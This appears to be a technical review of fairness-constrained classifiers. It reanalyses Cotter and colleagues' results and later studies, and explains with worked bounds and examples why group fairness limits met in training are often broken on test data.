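On Adult, the 0-1 swap mixture broke the limit by 1.8 points in training and 5.6 points on the test set. The unconstrained classifier's test violation was also 5.6 points, so the constraint did not reduce the violation on new data. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge the failure and point to the limit for Black high earners, a group with 345 training examples, 42 validation examples and 179 test examples. Changing the decision for one person moves the group's rate by 2.4 points on the validation set and 0.6 points on the test set. If this group fell short, the test violation corresponds to about ten people.

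Those counts do not match the stated split. The test set has 20% of the data but 32% of the group, about 66 more people than a random split would give on average, which is far too many to be chance. The Adult dataset comes with a fixed test set that contains a third of the data and would fit the counts better, so the counts may come from a different split than the one in the table of dataset sizes.

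Other constrained classifiers did better on the same test set. The 0-1 ext mixture missed the limit by 0.6 points with the same error as the 0-1 swap mixture, and the best single model from 0-1 ext met the limit. Even within 0-1 swap, the other three selection rules gave violations of 1.5 to 2.9 points. The bad result therefore comes from one variant and is weak evidence against exact multiplier updates in general.

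The mixture's training figures are also odd. Within one run, a reduced mixture can always match the uniform mixture's violation without a higher loss. Yet the uniform 0-1 swap mixture had a training violation of only 0.5 points and a slightly lower training error than the reduced one. The most likely explanation is that the two mixtures came from different runs, with step sizes chosen separately.

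Luck may also have contributed. The 0-1 swap mixture only just missed the limits in the earlier Adult test by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, but its closest equivalent in the later study missed the same limits by 2.9 points.

### COMPAS: the unconstrained classifier as a control

On COMPAS, the 0-1 swap mixture's violation rose from almost zero in training to 8.5 points on validation data. Much of this rise must come from the particular 612 people in the validation set rather than from overfitting the constraint. The unconstrained classifier was trained without any limits, and its violation rose even more, from 11.5 to 21.4 points. On the test set, which is twice as large, the 0-1 swap mixture's violation was 1.1 points and the unconstrained classifier's was 10.8.

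The table gives the change in violation from training to test, in percentage points, for every dataset with a separate test violation figure.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Hinge mixture | 0-1 swap mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Adult | −2.5 | +0.3 | +3.8 |
| COMPAS | −0.7 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Business Entity Resolution | +6.3 | +2.8 | +9.0 |
| Map Intent | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
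| Filtering | +0.6 | −0.1 | +1.3 |

The 0-1 swap mixture's violation rose by more than the control's on all six datasets. The difference ranged from half a point on Map Intent to 6.3 points on Adult, so fitting the constraint seems to add to the rise. But on Business Entity Resolution and Map Intent, most of the rise also occurs without any constraint. The Hinge mixture did worse than the control on three datasets and the same or better on the other three.

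The control is imperfect because the published figure is the largest violation over all the limits. An unconstrained classifier often has one group that is far worse than the rest, so its figure mostly reflects that group. A constrained classifier may have several groups at their limits, and its test figure is then the violation for whichever group happened to do worst. That alone can make its violation rise more than the unconstrained classifier's.

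### Business Entity Resolution: lower violations at a higher error

Among the public and Google tasks in the four-dataset table, Business Entity Resolution has the largest test violations. It has 19 limits, some of them on countries with few examples, and Cotter and colleagues say that 95% recall is very hard to reach in every country. If the worst violation is a country's recall, the unconstrained classifier finds 71% of the true matches in that country on the test set, the 0-1 swap mixture finds 86%, and the Hinge mixture finds 92%.

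In exchange, the Hinge mixture has an error of 25.4%, compared with 19.8% for the 0-1 swap mixture and 15.2% without limits. The difference between the two mixtures is too large to be due to chance in a test sample of 3,856 examples. It is hard to say which mixture is better, because neither meets the limits and they are at different points on the trade-off between recall and error. A fair comparison would train both methods to the same test violation and compare their errors, but the study did not do this.

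The Hinge method's violation also rose less between training and test, by 1.1 to 6.0 points across its four selection rules, compared with 5.9 to 10.3 points across the eight 0-1 variants. One reason may be that the method declares too many pairs a match, as its high error rates suggest. A classifier that does this has high recall on almost any sample, so its recall should fall less on test data.

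Scores near the threshold may be another reason. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) notes that models fitted to discrete fairness limits tend to have many scores close to zero, where a slight change in the data can flip a decision. The hinge penalizes any score that is less than a full unit past the threshold. Cotter and colleagues did not publish their models' scores, so neither explanation can be checked for this task.

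### The two largest datasets

Exact multiplier updates succeeded most clearly on Map Intent. The 0-1 swap mixture, which is a single model here, met all ten regional limits in training. Its test violation was 1.8 points, compared with 3.2 without limits and 3.1 for the Hinge mixture. Its test error was also lower, at 30.0%, compared with 31.0% without limits and 31.2% for the Hinge mixture.

Constraining a classifier cannot normally lower its training error, because unconstrained training could have chosen the same model. But the 0-1 swap model had a training error of 29.5%, compared with 30.9% for the unconstrained classifier, so unconstrained training failed to find a better model. Tuning the constrained variants involved two step sizes instead of one, and so more runs that might turn out well. Part of 0-1 swap's advantage on this dataset may come from this extra tuning rather than from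 its multiplier updates.

None of the four Hinge variants met the limits on Map Intent, even in training. Their violations were between 1.7 and 1.9 points, about the same as the unconstrained classifier's. A calculation that is not from the study suggests why. Suppose 30% of the examples with a given description are positive. The best decision is to mark them all negative, with an error of 30%. For a score f between −1 and 1, the average hinge is 0.3(1 − f) + 0.7(1 + f) = 1 + 0.4f, which is at least 0.6, twice that error. With labels this noisy, the hinge version of an accuracy limit therefore requires an error about half as large as the real limit allows. If every region then appears to be in violation, all ten multipliers keep growing and give little information about which regions actually miss their limits.

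On Filtering, the unconstrained classifier had a test error of 27.6%, compared with 39.7% for the current classifier. But in the worst region it got wrong 37% of the cases that the current classifier had decided correctly, far above the 5% limit. The 0-1 swap mixture reduced that share to 6.3%, with a test error of 32.4%, and the Hinge mixture reduced it to 4.9%, with a test error of 33.7%. All four Hinge variants met the limits on the test set, while all eight 0-1 variants exceeded them, by at most 2.3 points. With over a million training examples, the methods differ mainly in how close to the limit they end up.

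### Thresholding has no test of the limit

Thresholding combines a large set of unreliable labels with 1,814 examples that experts labelled carefully. The classifier had to reach 67% accuracy on the expert examples while making few errors on the large set. All twelve constrained classifiers met this limit or missed it by no more than 0.1 points. Two of them, the best single models from 0-1 swap and 0-1 ext, also had slightly lower test errors than the unconstrained classifier, while the other ten had slightly higher errors.

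However, the study measures this limit only on the expert examples used to enforce it, so the results cannot show whether it would hold on new ones. One result suggests that it might not. A model trained only on the expert examples had an error of 28.4% on them, but Cotter and colleagues report that earlier experiments with such training gave an error of 33% in cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the data it did not train on. If the two models are comparable, accuracy is 4 to 5 points lower on expert examples the model has not trained on.

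### How often the limits held

For the other six datasets, the published tables give both a training and a test violation figure for 72 constrained results. By a count of those results, 36 met every limit in training, and 20 of those 36 also met every limit on the test set.

The selection rule made a large difference. Fourteen of the 36 were reduced mixtures, and only three of these met the limits on the test set. The other 22 were single models or uniform mixtures, and 17 of them met the limits. The linear program stops at a violation at or very near zero, while the other rules often leave some slack. The results are not independent, since each dataset is shared by twelve of them.

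The best single model was also competitive with the reduced mixture on test data. In 18 comparisons (three methods on six datasets), the single model had a lower test violation eleven times, a higher one five times and an equal one twice. It had a lower test error nine times and a higher one six times. These figures give little reason to accept the mixture's random decisions in the hope of better results on new data.

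The best single model from 0-1 ext has the most attractive results on the public datasets. It met the limits on all three test sets, with errors of 9.5%, 14.3% and 31.0%, all within 0.2 points of the unconstrained classifier. On the three Google tasks, it broke the limits by 1.4 to 7.5 points. It also broke them by 8 points on the COMPAS validation data, so anyone who checked that data before using the model would have rejected it.

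### What Cotter and colleagues concluded

Cotter and colleagues give two different assessments of the 0-1 methods, which use exact multiplier updates. When discussing the results, they say that whether these methods find better solutions in practice "remains inconclusive". But in their conclusions, they call the methods' benefit on both training and test data their clearest experimental finding.

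The training results favor the 0-1 ext mixture over the Hinge mixture. The paper says that the 0-1 ext mixture had lower training error and lower training violation on all seven datasets. Its tables show lower error on six, all but Thresholding, and zero violation for both mixtures on five. Lower error at the same violation is still a clear advantage. On COMPAS, for instance, the training error is 31.5% for the 0-1 ext mixture and 37.1% for the Hinge mixture.

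On test data, the 0-1 ext mixture had a lower error than the Hinge mixture on all seven datasets. But its violation was higher on four of the six datasets where violations can be compared, and lower only on COMPAS and Map Intent. A practitioner who must stay within a limit therefore can't choose between the two on error alone.

The figures better support their view that swap regret is rarely worth its complexity. Across four selection rules and six datasets, 0-1 ext had a lower test violation than 0-1 swap in 19 of 24 comparisons, and a higher test error in 17. Four of the five cases in which 0-1 swap had the lower violation were on Map Intent, where its unusually good training error may reflect a lucky run. On COMPAS, 0-1 ext had the lower error under every selection rule and the lower violation under three of the four.

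They recommend either the 0-1 swap mixture or the best single model from 0-1 ext, and advise against using the hinge for both players. They chose these methods after seeing the test results, so those results make the methods look somewhat better than they would on new datasets. They also tell practitioners to expect to overfit the constraints and to leave some slack for it. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) take up that problem in a companion study, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*.

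### Later experiments with repeated runs

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, applied exact multiplier updates to pruning, which removes most of a neural network's weights so that it can run on small devices. Pruning can harm some groups more than others, so they required that no group's accuracy drop by more than a set number of points beyond the overall drop. They ran each experiment five times. Their limits are on accuracy, not positive rates, but both rely on counts without gradients.

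Their results, in percentage points with standard deviations over the five runs, give the worst group's excess loss of accuracy:

| Dataset and groups | Limit | Unconstrained, training | Unconstrained, test | Constrained, training | Constrained, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, by race | 2 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 2.0 ± 0.3 |
| UTKFace, by race and gender | 3 | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 2.3 ± 1.0 |
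| CIFAR-100, by image class | 2 | 3.0 ± 0.9 | 14.3 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 13.8 ± 1.2 |

FairFace and UTKFace contain face photographs, and CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes. The UTKFace row is for networks with 90% of their weights removed.

On average over the runs, the constrained networks met the limit in training on all three datasets. This is the best evidence that the training results of Cotter and colleagues were not luck. An alternative that equalises the groups' losses, which are smooth, exceeded the limit by 5.7 points on the CIFAR-100 training set. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule, because the alternative also has a different goal.

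Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that every method they tried, including their own, fails to prevent unequal harm on unseen data. The CIFAR-100 results clearly support this, with a test figure almost seven times the limit. The figure worsened by 11.3 points between training and test for the unconstrained networks and by 12.2 for the constrained ones, so nearly all of the deterioration occurs even without a constraint. These networks classify over 99% of the training images correctly but only 65% of the test images, so training accuracy is a poor guide to which classes will suffer. The conclusion is too harsh for the face datasets, where the constrained networks' average test figures are within the limits, although the benefit on new data is still small. On UTKFace, the constraint removed 9 points of excess loss in training but only 0.8 points on the test set, less than the standard deviation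 between runs.

In their benchmark, Kliachkin and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000, with a limit on the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. They ran each algorithm ten times. Two methods based on the augmented Lagrangian met the limit in training, but their constraint values fell slightly below zero on the test set.

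Limiting the loss only slightly reduced the gap in positive rates. Kliachkin and colleagues report the groups' average distance from the mean rate, which is half the gap when there are two groups. Without limits, the gap on the test set was about 20 points. The smoothed version of the augmented Lagrangian reduced it to 17 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs. For another algorithm, Stochastic Ghost, the standard deviation was nearly 5 points. The datasets and models differ from those of 2019, so this is only a rough guide to how much a single run can vary, but a spread that large would obscure most of the differences between methods in the earlier tables.

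## Why a limit met in training is broken on new data

Of the 36 results from Cotter and colleagues that met every limit in training, 16 broke at least one on the test set. Such failures have six main causes: chance differences between small samples, training that leaves no margin, reporting only the worst group, overfitting the constraint to the training examples, reusing one validation set, and a change in the population. These causes have different signs, so a practitioner can often tell them apart.

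A constraint has a training violation, counted on the training examples, and a test violation, counted on the test set. It also has a true violation, which is what the classifier would show on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same population. Nobody observes the true violation directly, but it splits the rise from training to test into two parts:

> test − training = (true − training) + (test − true)

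The second part is measurement noise. Suppose a group's positive rate may not exceed 30%, and the test set contains 100 of its members. A classifier with a true rate of 32% appears to meet the limit more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 28% appears to break it more than a quarter of the time.

### Small groups have noisy rates

If a group's positive rate in the population is p, the rate measured on n of its members has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 30%, this is 4.6 percentage points with 100 members and 0.46 points with 10,000. The size of the whole dataset does not affect the error, so a group that makes up 0.1% of a million records has the same standard error as any other group of 1,000 with the same positive rate.

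Parity compares two rates that both vary from sample to sample. For the bank that approves 40% of 600 applicants in group A and 30% of 400 in group B, the gap between the overall rate and B's rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2 points of slack.

Noise in the training sample also adds to the difference between a group's measured positive rates in training and test. If group B has 400 members in training and 100 in the test set, that difference has a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, even for a classifier fitted to neither sample.

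Sampling error raises some violations and lowers others, and it affects unconstrained classifiers too. A practitioner can recognise it by repeating the random split many times. The changes in violation from training to new data should average about zero, and their typical size should halve when the group is four times as large.

### Training leaves no margin

Lowering a group's violation often reduces accuracy, and when it does, training lowers the violation only as far as the limit requires. A constraint that can be met without losing accuracy may be satisfied by a margin.

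Even if a group's true rate, and not only its training rate, is exactly at the 30% ceiling, the rate measured on a new sample will exceed 30% about half the time. A larger sample makes the excess smaller but no less frequent. When the sample breaks the limit, the average excess is 0.8 standard errors, which is 3.7 percentage points with 100 group members in the sample and 0.37 points with 10,000.

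If ten groups are exactly at their limits, each has about a ½ chance of passing on a fresh sample. If their samples are also independent, all ten pass about once in a thousand fresh samples (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). This calculation applies to separate ceilings or floors for each group. Under parity with the overall rate, the groups cannot all be at a limit with positive slack, because their gaps, weighted by group size, average zero. With no slack, they can all be at the limit, but a fresh sample then breaks it unless every group has exactly the same measured rate.

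Training without a margin typically produces training violations at or just below zero and test violations on both sides of zero. The reduced mixtures of Cotter and colleagues show this pattern, and most of those that met every limit in training broke at least one on the test set.

When the best model only just meets a limit, training on a sample can also pick a worse model. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) construct a problem with two candidate models, one of which has half the loss of the other. Both are feasible on the whole population, but the better model meets both constraints exactly. The sampling errors are linked so that any error breaks one of the two constraints for the better model. Training on a sample therefore picks the worse model, however large the sample. The problem is contrived, but it shows that more data does not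 always help when a limit is met with no margin.

### The worst group looks worse than it is

When several groups are close to their limits, the group with the largest measured violation is usually one whose violation looks larger in the sample by chance. The largest measured violation, often the only figure in published results, is therefore too high on average. The next table assumes that the samples are independent and that every group's true rate is exactly at a 30% ceiling, so the true largest violation is zero.

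| Members per group | Standard error of one rate | Average largest violation, 10 groups | Average largest violation, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 7.1 points | 10.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

Measures that use absolute differences are biased upward even with one group, because a chance difference in either direction counts as a violation. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal and colleagues) measures parity on test data by the largest absolute difference between a group's positive rate and the overall rate. A classifier with perfect parity in the population would almost always score above zero on a test sample.

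The remedy for the bias is to publish each group's figure along with the group's size. The largest violation is mostly noise if a different group comes out worst on every new sample, but it probably reflects a real problem if the same group is always worst.

### Fitting the constraint to particular people

The causes described so far would affect even a classifier that someone chose before seeing any data. Training adds another cause because it fits the classifier to the data, and a flexible model can meet a limit on the training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones.

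A network might memorise which of the thousand loan applicants would repay, and approve 300 people in A and 100 in B. B's approval rate would then be 25% and the overall rate 40%. To bring B within 2 points of the overall rate, the network must approve 87 more people in B. It could memorise those 87 people as exceptions and leave its other decisions unchanged. B's rate would then be 1.95 points below the overall rate in training, but the gap might still be 15 points among new applicants.

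Learning theory limits how far this can go through uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every model that training could have picked. Chamon and colleagues write it as a bound ζ that depends on the number of examples N and the permitted chance of failure δ. For a rate, it means that with probability at least 1 − δ:

> |true rate − rate measured on N examples| ≤ ζ(N, δ), for all θ at once

For one classifier fixed in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) gives ζ = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N). For a whole class of models, Chamon and colleagues give a bound that depends on the class's VC dimension d:

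> ζ = √( [1 + ln(4(2N)^d / δ)] / N )

The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of positives and negatives. A linear classifier with 32 features and an intercept has a VC dimension of 33. At 95% confidence, the two bounds are:

| Examples in the group | One classifier fixed in advance | Every linear classifier with 32 features |
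|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 51 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 18 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 2.2 points |

The last column covers the worst possible population and choice of classifier, so real gaps are usually much smaller. The formula is more useful for showing how the bound changes with d and N. The bound grows roughly as √d and shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√N.

Chamon and colleagues also give a version of the bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in a class can match random coin flips on a sample. For a network that can memorise any pattern of decisions, this complexity is about one half, which puts the bound above 100 percentage points. Such a network may still meet its limits on new data, but this kind of argument cannot guarantee it.

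For training with multipliers, they prove that a random mixture of the models from all rounds exceeds each limit by at most ζ, plus a term that shrinks as training gets longer. The N in this bound is the number of examples used to measure that constraint, which they warn can be much smaller than the whole dataset, particularly for minorities.

In their companion study, Cotter and colleagues reach a similar result for training on a single dataset, using essentially the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. The study's bound on the violation also includes a term that grows with the complexity of the model class. Removing that term requires separate data for the constraints, which the next section covers.

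According to these bounds, a richer class of models may contain a more accurate classifier that meets the limits, but it also makes the training rates less reliable estimates of the rates on new data. Chamon and colleagues conclude that scarce data is a reason both to use simpler models and to relax the constraints.

Unlike sampling error, this kind of overfitting tends to push the violation in one direction. Over many random splits, the constrained classifier's violation rises on average from training to new data, and it rises more than that of an unconstrained classifier of the same design. The rise should also be larger for larger models and smaller with more training examples. Establishing any of these patterns requires more than one split.

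### Networks that memorise their training data

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argue in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* that deep networks overfit fairness objectives. In one test, they trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, adding penalties meant to equalise performance between men and women. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The table shows the gap in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions and converted to points out of 100.

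| Penalty during training | Training | Validation (about 44,700 images) | Test (234 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalised odds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Disparate impact | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that training with a penalty can leave a model less fair than training without one. Later work has repeated the finding, and *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as "a very serious over-fitting issue".

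The CheXpert figures do not support so strong a conclusion. On the large validation set, every gap is about 1 point or less. The alarming figures all come from the 234 test images, about 105 of them of women. If 20 of those women had a given condition, an AUC of 80 for women would have a standard error of about 6 points. The test set also seems to differ from the rest of the data. Radiologists labelled it specially, and the model without a penalty had an average AUC for men of 82 on it, compared with 75 on the validation set.

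In the training column, the network already had an AUC of about 95 for both sexes without any penalty, so a penalty had almost no gap to close. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. A network that classifies every training example correctly has an error rate of zero in every group. During training, it therefore meets any constraint based on errors, and the penalty stops having an effect. They call this an "illusion of fairness".

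Veldanda and colleagues tested MinDiff, a penalty from Google's TensorFlow tools, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair. Only 6% of the blond people in the data are men, and ordinary training misses blond men far more often than blond women. MinDiff is meant to reduce that difference. The researchers trained networks of several widths, ten times each. Networks with more than 11 channels in their first block could memorise the training set.

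| Width | Gap in missed blonds, no penalty | Gap with the strongest penalty | Error, no penalty | Error with the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 points | 37.1 points | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 42.5 points | 41.6 points | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The penalty reduced the gap by almost 12 points in the small network and by 1 point in the large one, and the 1-point reduction is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. In large networks, the training loss and the gap on the training data both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps.

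Some ways of limiting memorisation lowered the error, as expected if memorisation is the cause. Veldanda and colleagues compared errors after setting a separate threshold for each sex to keep the gap within 10 points. The widest network trained with MinDiff had an error of 6.1%. Stopping training early lowered this to 4.7%, as did flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level. Strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters, raised the error to 6.6%.

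They point out that this illusion doesn't arise with parity. A network that memorises the loan applicants' labels still has a 15-point gap between the overall rate and B's rate, so a parity constraint stays active. But the network can meet that constraint by memorising exceptions, as in the example with 87 people. Large networks can therefore fail both kinds of limit, but only a limit based on errors appears satisfied automatically once the labels are memorised.

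Model size does not fully explain why the limits are broken on new data, since *FIFA* (2022) reports that fairness constraints generalised poorly in both large and small models. Its proposed method improved the results, but the paper warns that many settings still need better training data.

### Measuring fairness overfitting on COMPAS

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how much the parity gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions, rose from training to test data. For each training size n, they drew 2n records from COMPAS 21 times and randomly split each draw into equal training and test halves in 50 different ways, which makes 1,050 training runs per method. The methods were ordinary training and three penalties that push a neural network towards parity.

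All the methods had a larger gap on test data than in training, especially with few examples. Some penalties slightly reduced this rise, while others made it up to twice as large as in ordinary training. Part of the rise is a bias from measuring the gap as an absolute difference, which would be positive on a fresh sample even with exact parity. Still, the design gives good evidence that the rise depends on the training method as well as the number of examples.

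Their theory explains the rise through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Write n₀ and n₁ for the numbers of training examples in the two groups. When the bound uses all the training examples at once, it is approximately:

> average rise in the gap ≤ [ 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2) ] × √(n I / 2)

Here I is the mutual information between the trained model and the training examples' features and groups. It excludes labels because parity does not use them. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 8.9√I points if the two groups are the same size, and 24.4√I points if one has 900 examples and the other 100. For equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, the bound depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label.

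The mutual information of a neural network's parameters can be so large that this first bound is useless in practice. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive another from the experiment's design. They arrange the 2n records in pairs and flip a coin to choose which member of each pair goes into training. The new bound depends on how much the difference between the training and test gaps reveals about a single flip. One flip carries at most 0.69 units of information, so with 1,000 evenly split training examples the bound is at most about 15 points. If the information is 0.01, the bound falls to 1.8 points.

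On COMPAS, this bound stayed above the measured rise and followed it closely across methods. It is more useful for explaining the rise than for predicting it, because estimating the information requires training many models and measuring their gaps, and those measurements already give the rise.

The published test gaps also show that a poor test result need not come from overfitting. These are the gaps between men and women on COMPAS, in percentage points:

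| Penalty | 250 training examples | 2,500 training examples | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP (difference in average predictions) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC (a measure of statistical dependence) | 10.1 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover (mutual information) | 12.8 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Ten times as much data halved the gap under the DiffDP penalty, as expected if sampling error or overfitting caused it. The gap barely changed under the other two penalties, probably because, at the strength used, they did not achieve parity even in training.

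Balanced batching draws half of every training batch from each group. Laakom and colleagues present this as a consequence of their theory and say that it cuts the test gap by an order of magnitude. That is true of some of their results, such as HSIC with 2,500 examples, but not of Prejudice Remover on COMPAS. A smaller test gap does not prove better generalisation, because balancing may instead enforce parity more strongly in training.

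A gap of 0.3 points is too small to be a typical difference in positive rates. COMPAS has about 6,000 usable records. Even if all of them were test data, split evenly between two groups that each had an underlying positive rate of 40%, chance alone would produce an average gap of 1 point. The figures therefore probably compare average predicted probabilities, which are less noisy than counts, or come from classifiers that give almost everyone the same prediction. Either way, they do not show that a limit on positive rates would hold to within 0.3 points.

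### Reusing one validation set

A validation set becomes a less reliable check on the chosen model as more models are compared on it. Suppose a training run has saved 100 models, all with a true violation of exactly zero, and the validation set has 400 members of the group. At a 30% positive rate, each measured violation has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 100 measured violations would average −5.7 points. The model with that lowest value would seem to be well within the limit but would break it on about half of new test sets.

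Saved models from one run agree about most people, so choosing among them does less harm than choosing among independent models. In a group of 400, if two models have the same true rate but disagree about 10% of members, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. The harm also grows slowly with the number of models. For the same group, the margin of error guaranteed with 95% probability widens from 6.8 points for one model to 10.2 for 100 and 12.7 for 10,000.

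Choosing a model by its validation results contributes to the problem when the chosen model does worse on an untouched test set than on the validation set, while the rejected models on average do not. The effect is strongest when the practitioner chooses the model with the lowest measured violation. A practitioner who adjusts the model after seeing the test results is using the test set as a second validation set.

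Cherepanova and colleagues tried applying their penalties to the validation set instead of the training set. The gaps in AUC on the 234 test images were 5.4 to 9.1 points, compared with 4.7 without a penalty. The researchers suggest that the network had overfitted the validation set, but the gap on that set also grew, from 0.7 points to between 0.8 and 1.0. They also mention a simpler explanation that fits these figures better, that the penalties were poor surrogates for a gap in AUC.

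### The population changes

All the bounds above assume that new examples come from the same population as the training examples. If they don't, a limit met in training can be broken however large the samples are. Suppose a classifier approves 50% of homeowners and 20% of renters in group B, and a third of B's applicants own their homes. B's approval rate is then 30%. If the share of homeowners falls to a sixth, B's rate drops to 25% although the classifier has not changed.

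Parity with the overall positive rate can fail even if each group's rate stays the same, because the overall rate also depends on the groups' shares of applicants. If group A has a rate of 40%, group B has a rate of 37%, and A makes up 60% of applicants, B is 1.8 points below the overall rate, within a 2-point slack. If A grows to 80% of applicants, the gap becomes 2.4 points. A limit on the difference between the two groups' rates would not be affected by this change.

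In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues replaced the old Adult dataset with newer US Census data covering every state. They trained income classifiers on data from one state, with and without a correction for equal opportunity, and tested them on the others. Both accuracy and the gap between groups changed unpredictably from state to state, and a correction that worked in the state where they fitted it did not reliably work elsewhere.

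Cherepanova and colleagues found a similar failure within one dataset of faces. They trained a face recognition network to separate women's faces more widely, because it recognised women less accurately than men. On the validation set, which contained new photographs of people from the training set, the gap in accuracy fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. On photographs of people who were not in the training set, it rose from 4.2 points to 8.1. The validation set did not represent the people on whom such a system would be used.

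To check whether the limit is broken because the population has changed, a practitioner can run the same classifier on a fresh random sample from the old population. If it still meets the limit there but breaks it on a large sample of current cases, the population has changed, and collecting more of the old data will not help.

### When the gap is small

Arguably, the rise from training to test is usually too small to matter. In the companion study, Cotter and colleagues write only that limits met in training "should be expected to be slightly violated" on test data from the same population. An experiment by Chamon and colleagues on COMPAS supports this. They required the predicted reoffending rate of each racial group to be at most 1 point above the overall rate. On the test set, a constrained logistic classifier's rate for African-Americans was 1.5 points above the average across races.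 Without the constraint, their rate was almost 14 points above the overall rate. The constrained classifier exceeded the limit by about half a point, which is well within the sampling error of a test set containing a fifth of COMPAS.

A limit met in training roughly holds on new data when the model is simple, every constrained group has thousands of examples, there are only a few limits, and the new cases resemble the old ones. At a 30% positive rate, sampling error is then roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model has little ability to memorise exceptions. The limit cannot be relied on to hold for groups of a hundred, for dozens of limits at once, or for networks that classify their training data almost perfectly under a limit based on errors.

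Even a small gap matters if the limit is strict, because a rate of 30.1% breaks a 30% ceiling. Confirming that a gap is small is also hard, because a test set would need about 33,600 members of the group to distinguish a true excess of half a percentage point from zero at two standard errors.

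## Setting multipliers or thresholds on separate data

A flexible model can meet a limit by making exceptions for particular people in its training data. One remedy is to check the limit, during training, on data not used to fit the model. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers*, Cotter and colleagues split the training data in half, fit the model on one half and adjust the multipliers according to exact rates on the other. They treat a multiplier like any other training setting that practitioners choose on validation data. A simpler remedy is to train without limits and then set a threshold for each group on separate data, but each decision then requires the person's group.

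### The two-dataset algorithm

We call the two parts the model half and the constraint half. Training follows 0-1 swap, the algorithm based on the proxy-Lagrangian, except that each round draws two batches, one from each half. The gradient step on θ uses the loss and the hinge constraints computed on the model half's batch. The exact violations on the constraint half's batch determine how the weights on the loss and the constraints change.

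The network in the previous section brings the approval gap down to 1.95 points by memorising 87 people in group B. With a single dataset, the constraint then looks satisfied and its multiplier stops growing. But the gap on the constraint half might still be 15 points, and a multiplier set there would keep growing. Training can respond only by changing the network's decisions on the model half, where the network may have to approve far more of B than the limit requires.

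The constraint half influences the model only through the weights. With five constraints there are six weights that sum to one, which leaves five free numbers, however many parameters the model has. For their proof, Cotter and colleagues analyse a version that rounds the weights to the nearest point on a fixed grid. For each grid point, an ideal optimiser finds a model using only the model half, and it always returns the same model for the same weights. The list of models that training could produce is therefore fixed before the constraint half is used. Its length depends on the number of constraints and how fine the grid is, so a deep network's list is no longer than a linear classifier's.

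### The bound, with numbers

For every model on the list, with probability at least 1 − δ, each violation measured on the constraint half differs from the true violation by less than:

> B √( [ m ln(10B̃/ε) + ln(2m/δ) ] / 2n )

Here m is the number of constraints, n is the number of examples in the constraint half, and ε is the tolerance that sets how fine the grid is. B is the range of values one example can contribute to a constraint, and B̃ is the largest absolute value one example can contribute to the loss or to a hinge constraint.

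With 5 constraints, 5,000 examples, B and B̃ both equal to 1, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the two terms in the bracket are 34.5 and 5.3. Dividing their sum by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. The same calculation for a single model fixed in advance gives 2.3 points, so searching a grid of up to 10¹⁵ models adds only 4 points. By comparison, the complexity-based bound in the previous section gives 25 points for one rate of a linear classifier with 32 features and 5,000 examples.

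The final mixture's violation on new data is at most this bound plus ε/λ̄₀, where λ̄₀ is the average weight on the loss. The second term is large when the limits are hard to meet even on the constraint half. The guarantee on the loss still depends on the model's complexity, because the loss is computed on the model half.

### Small groups defeat the bound

A range of 1 is too small for most limits on groups. The theorem requires each constraint to be an average over all the examples, so members of a small group must be weighted more heavily. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a positive decision for one of its members adds 1/0.05 = 20 to the sum that gives the group's rate. Under parity with the overall rate, a positive decision contributes 1 for a person outside the group and 1 − 20 = −19 for a member, a range of 20. The bound becomes 20 × 0.063 = 1.26, or 1.48 if B̃ is also raised to 20,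 as the definition requires. The bound is useless for that group because the gap between two rates can't exceed 1.

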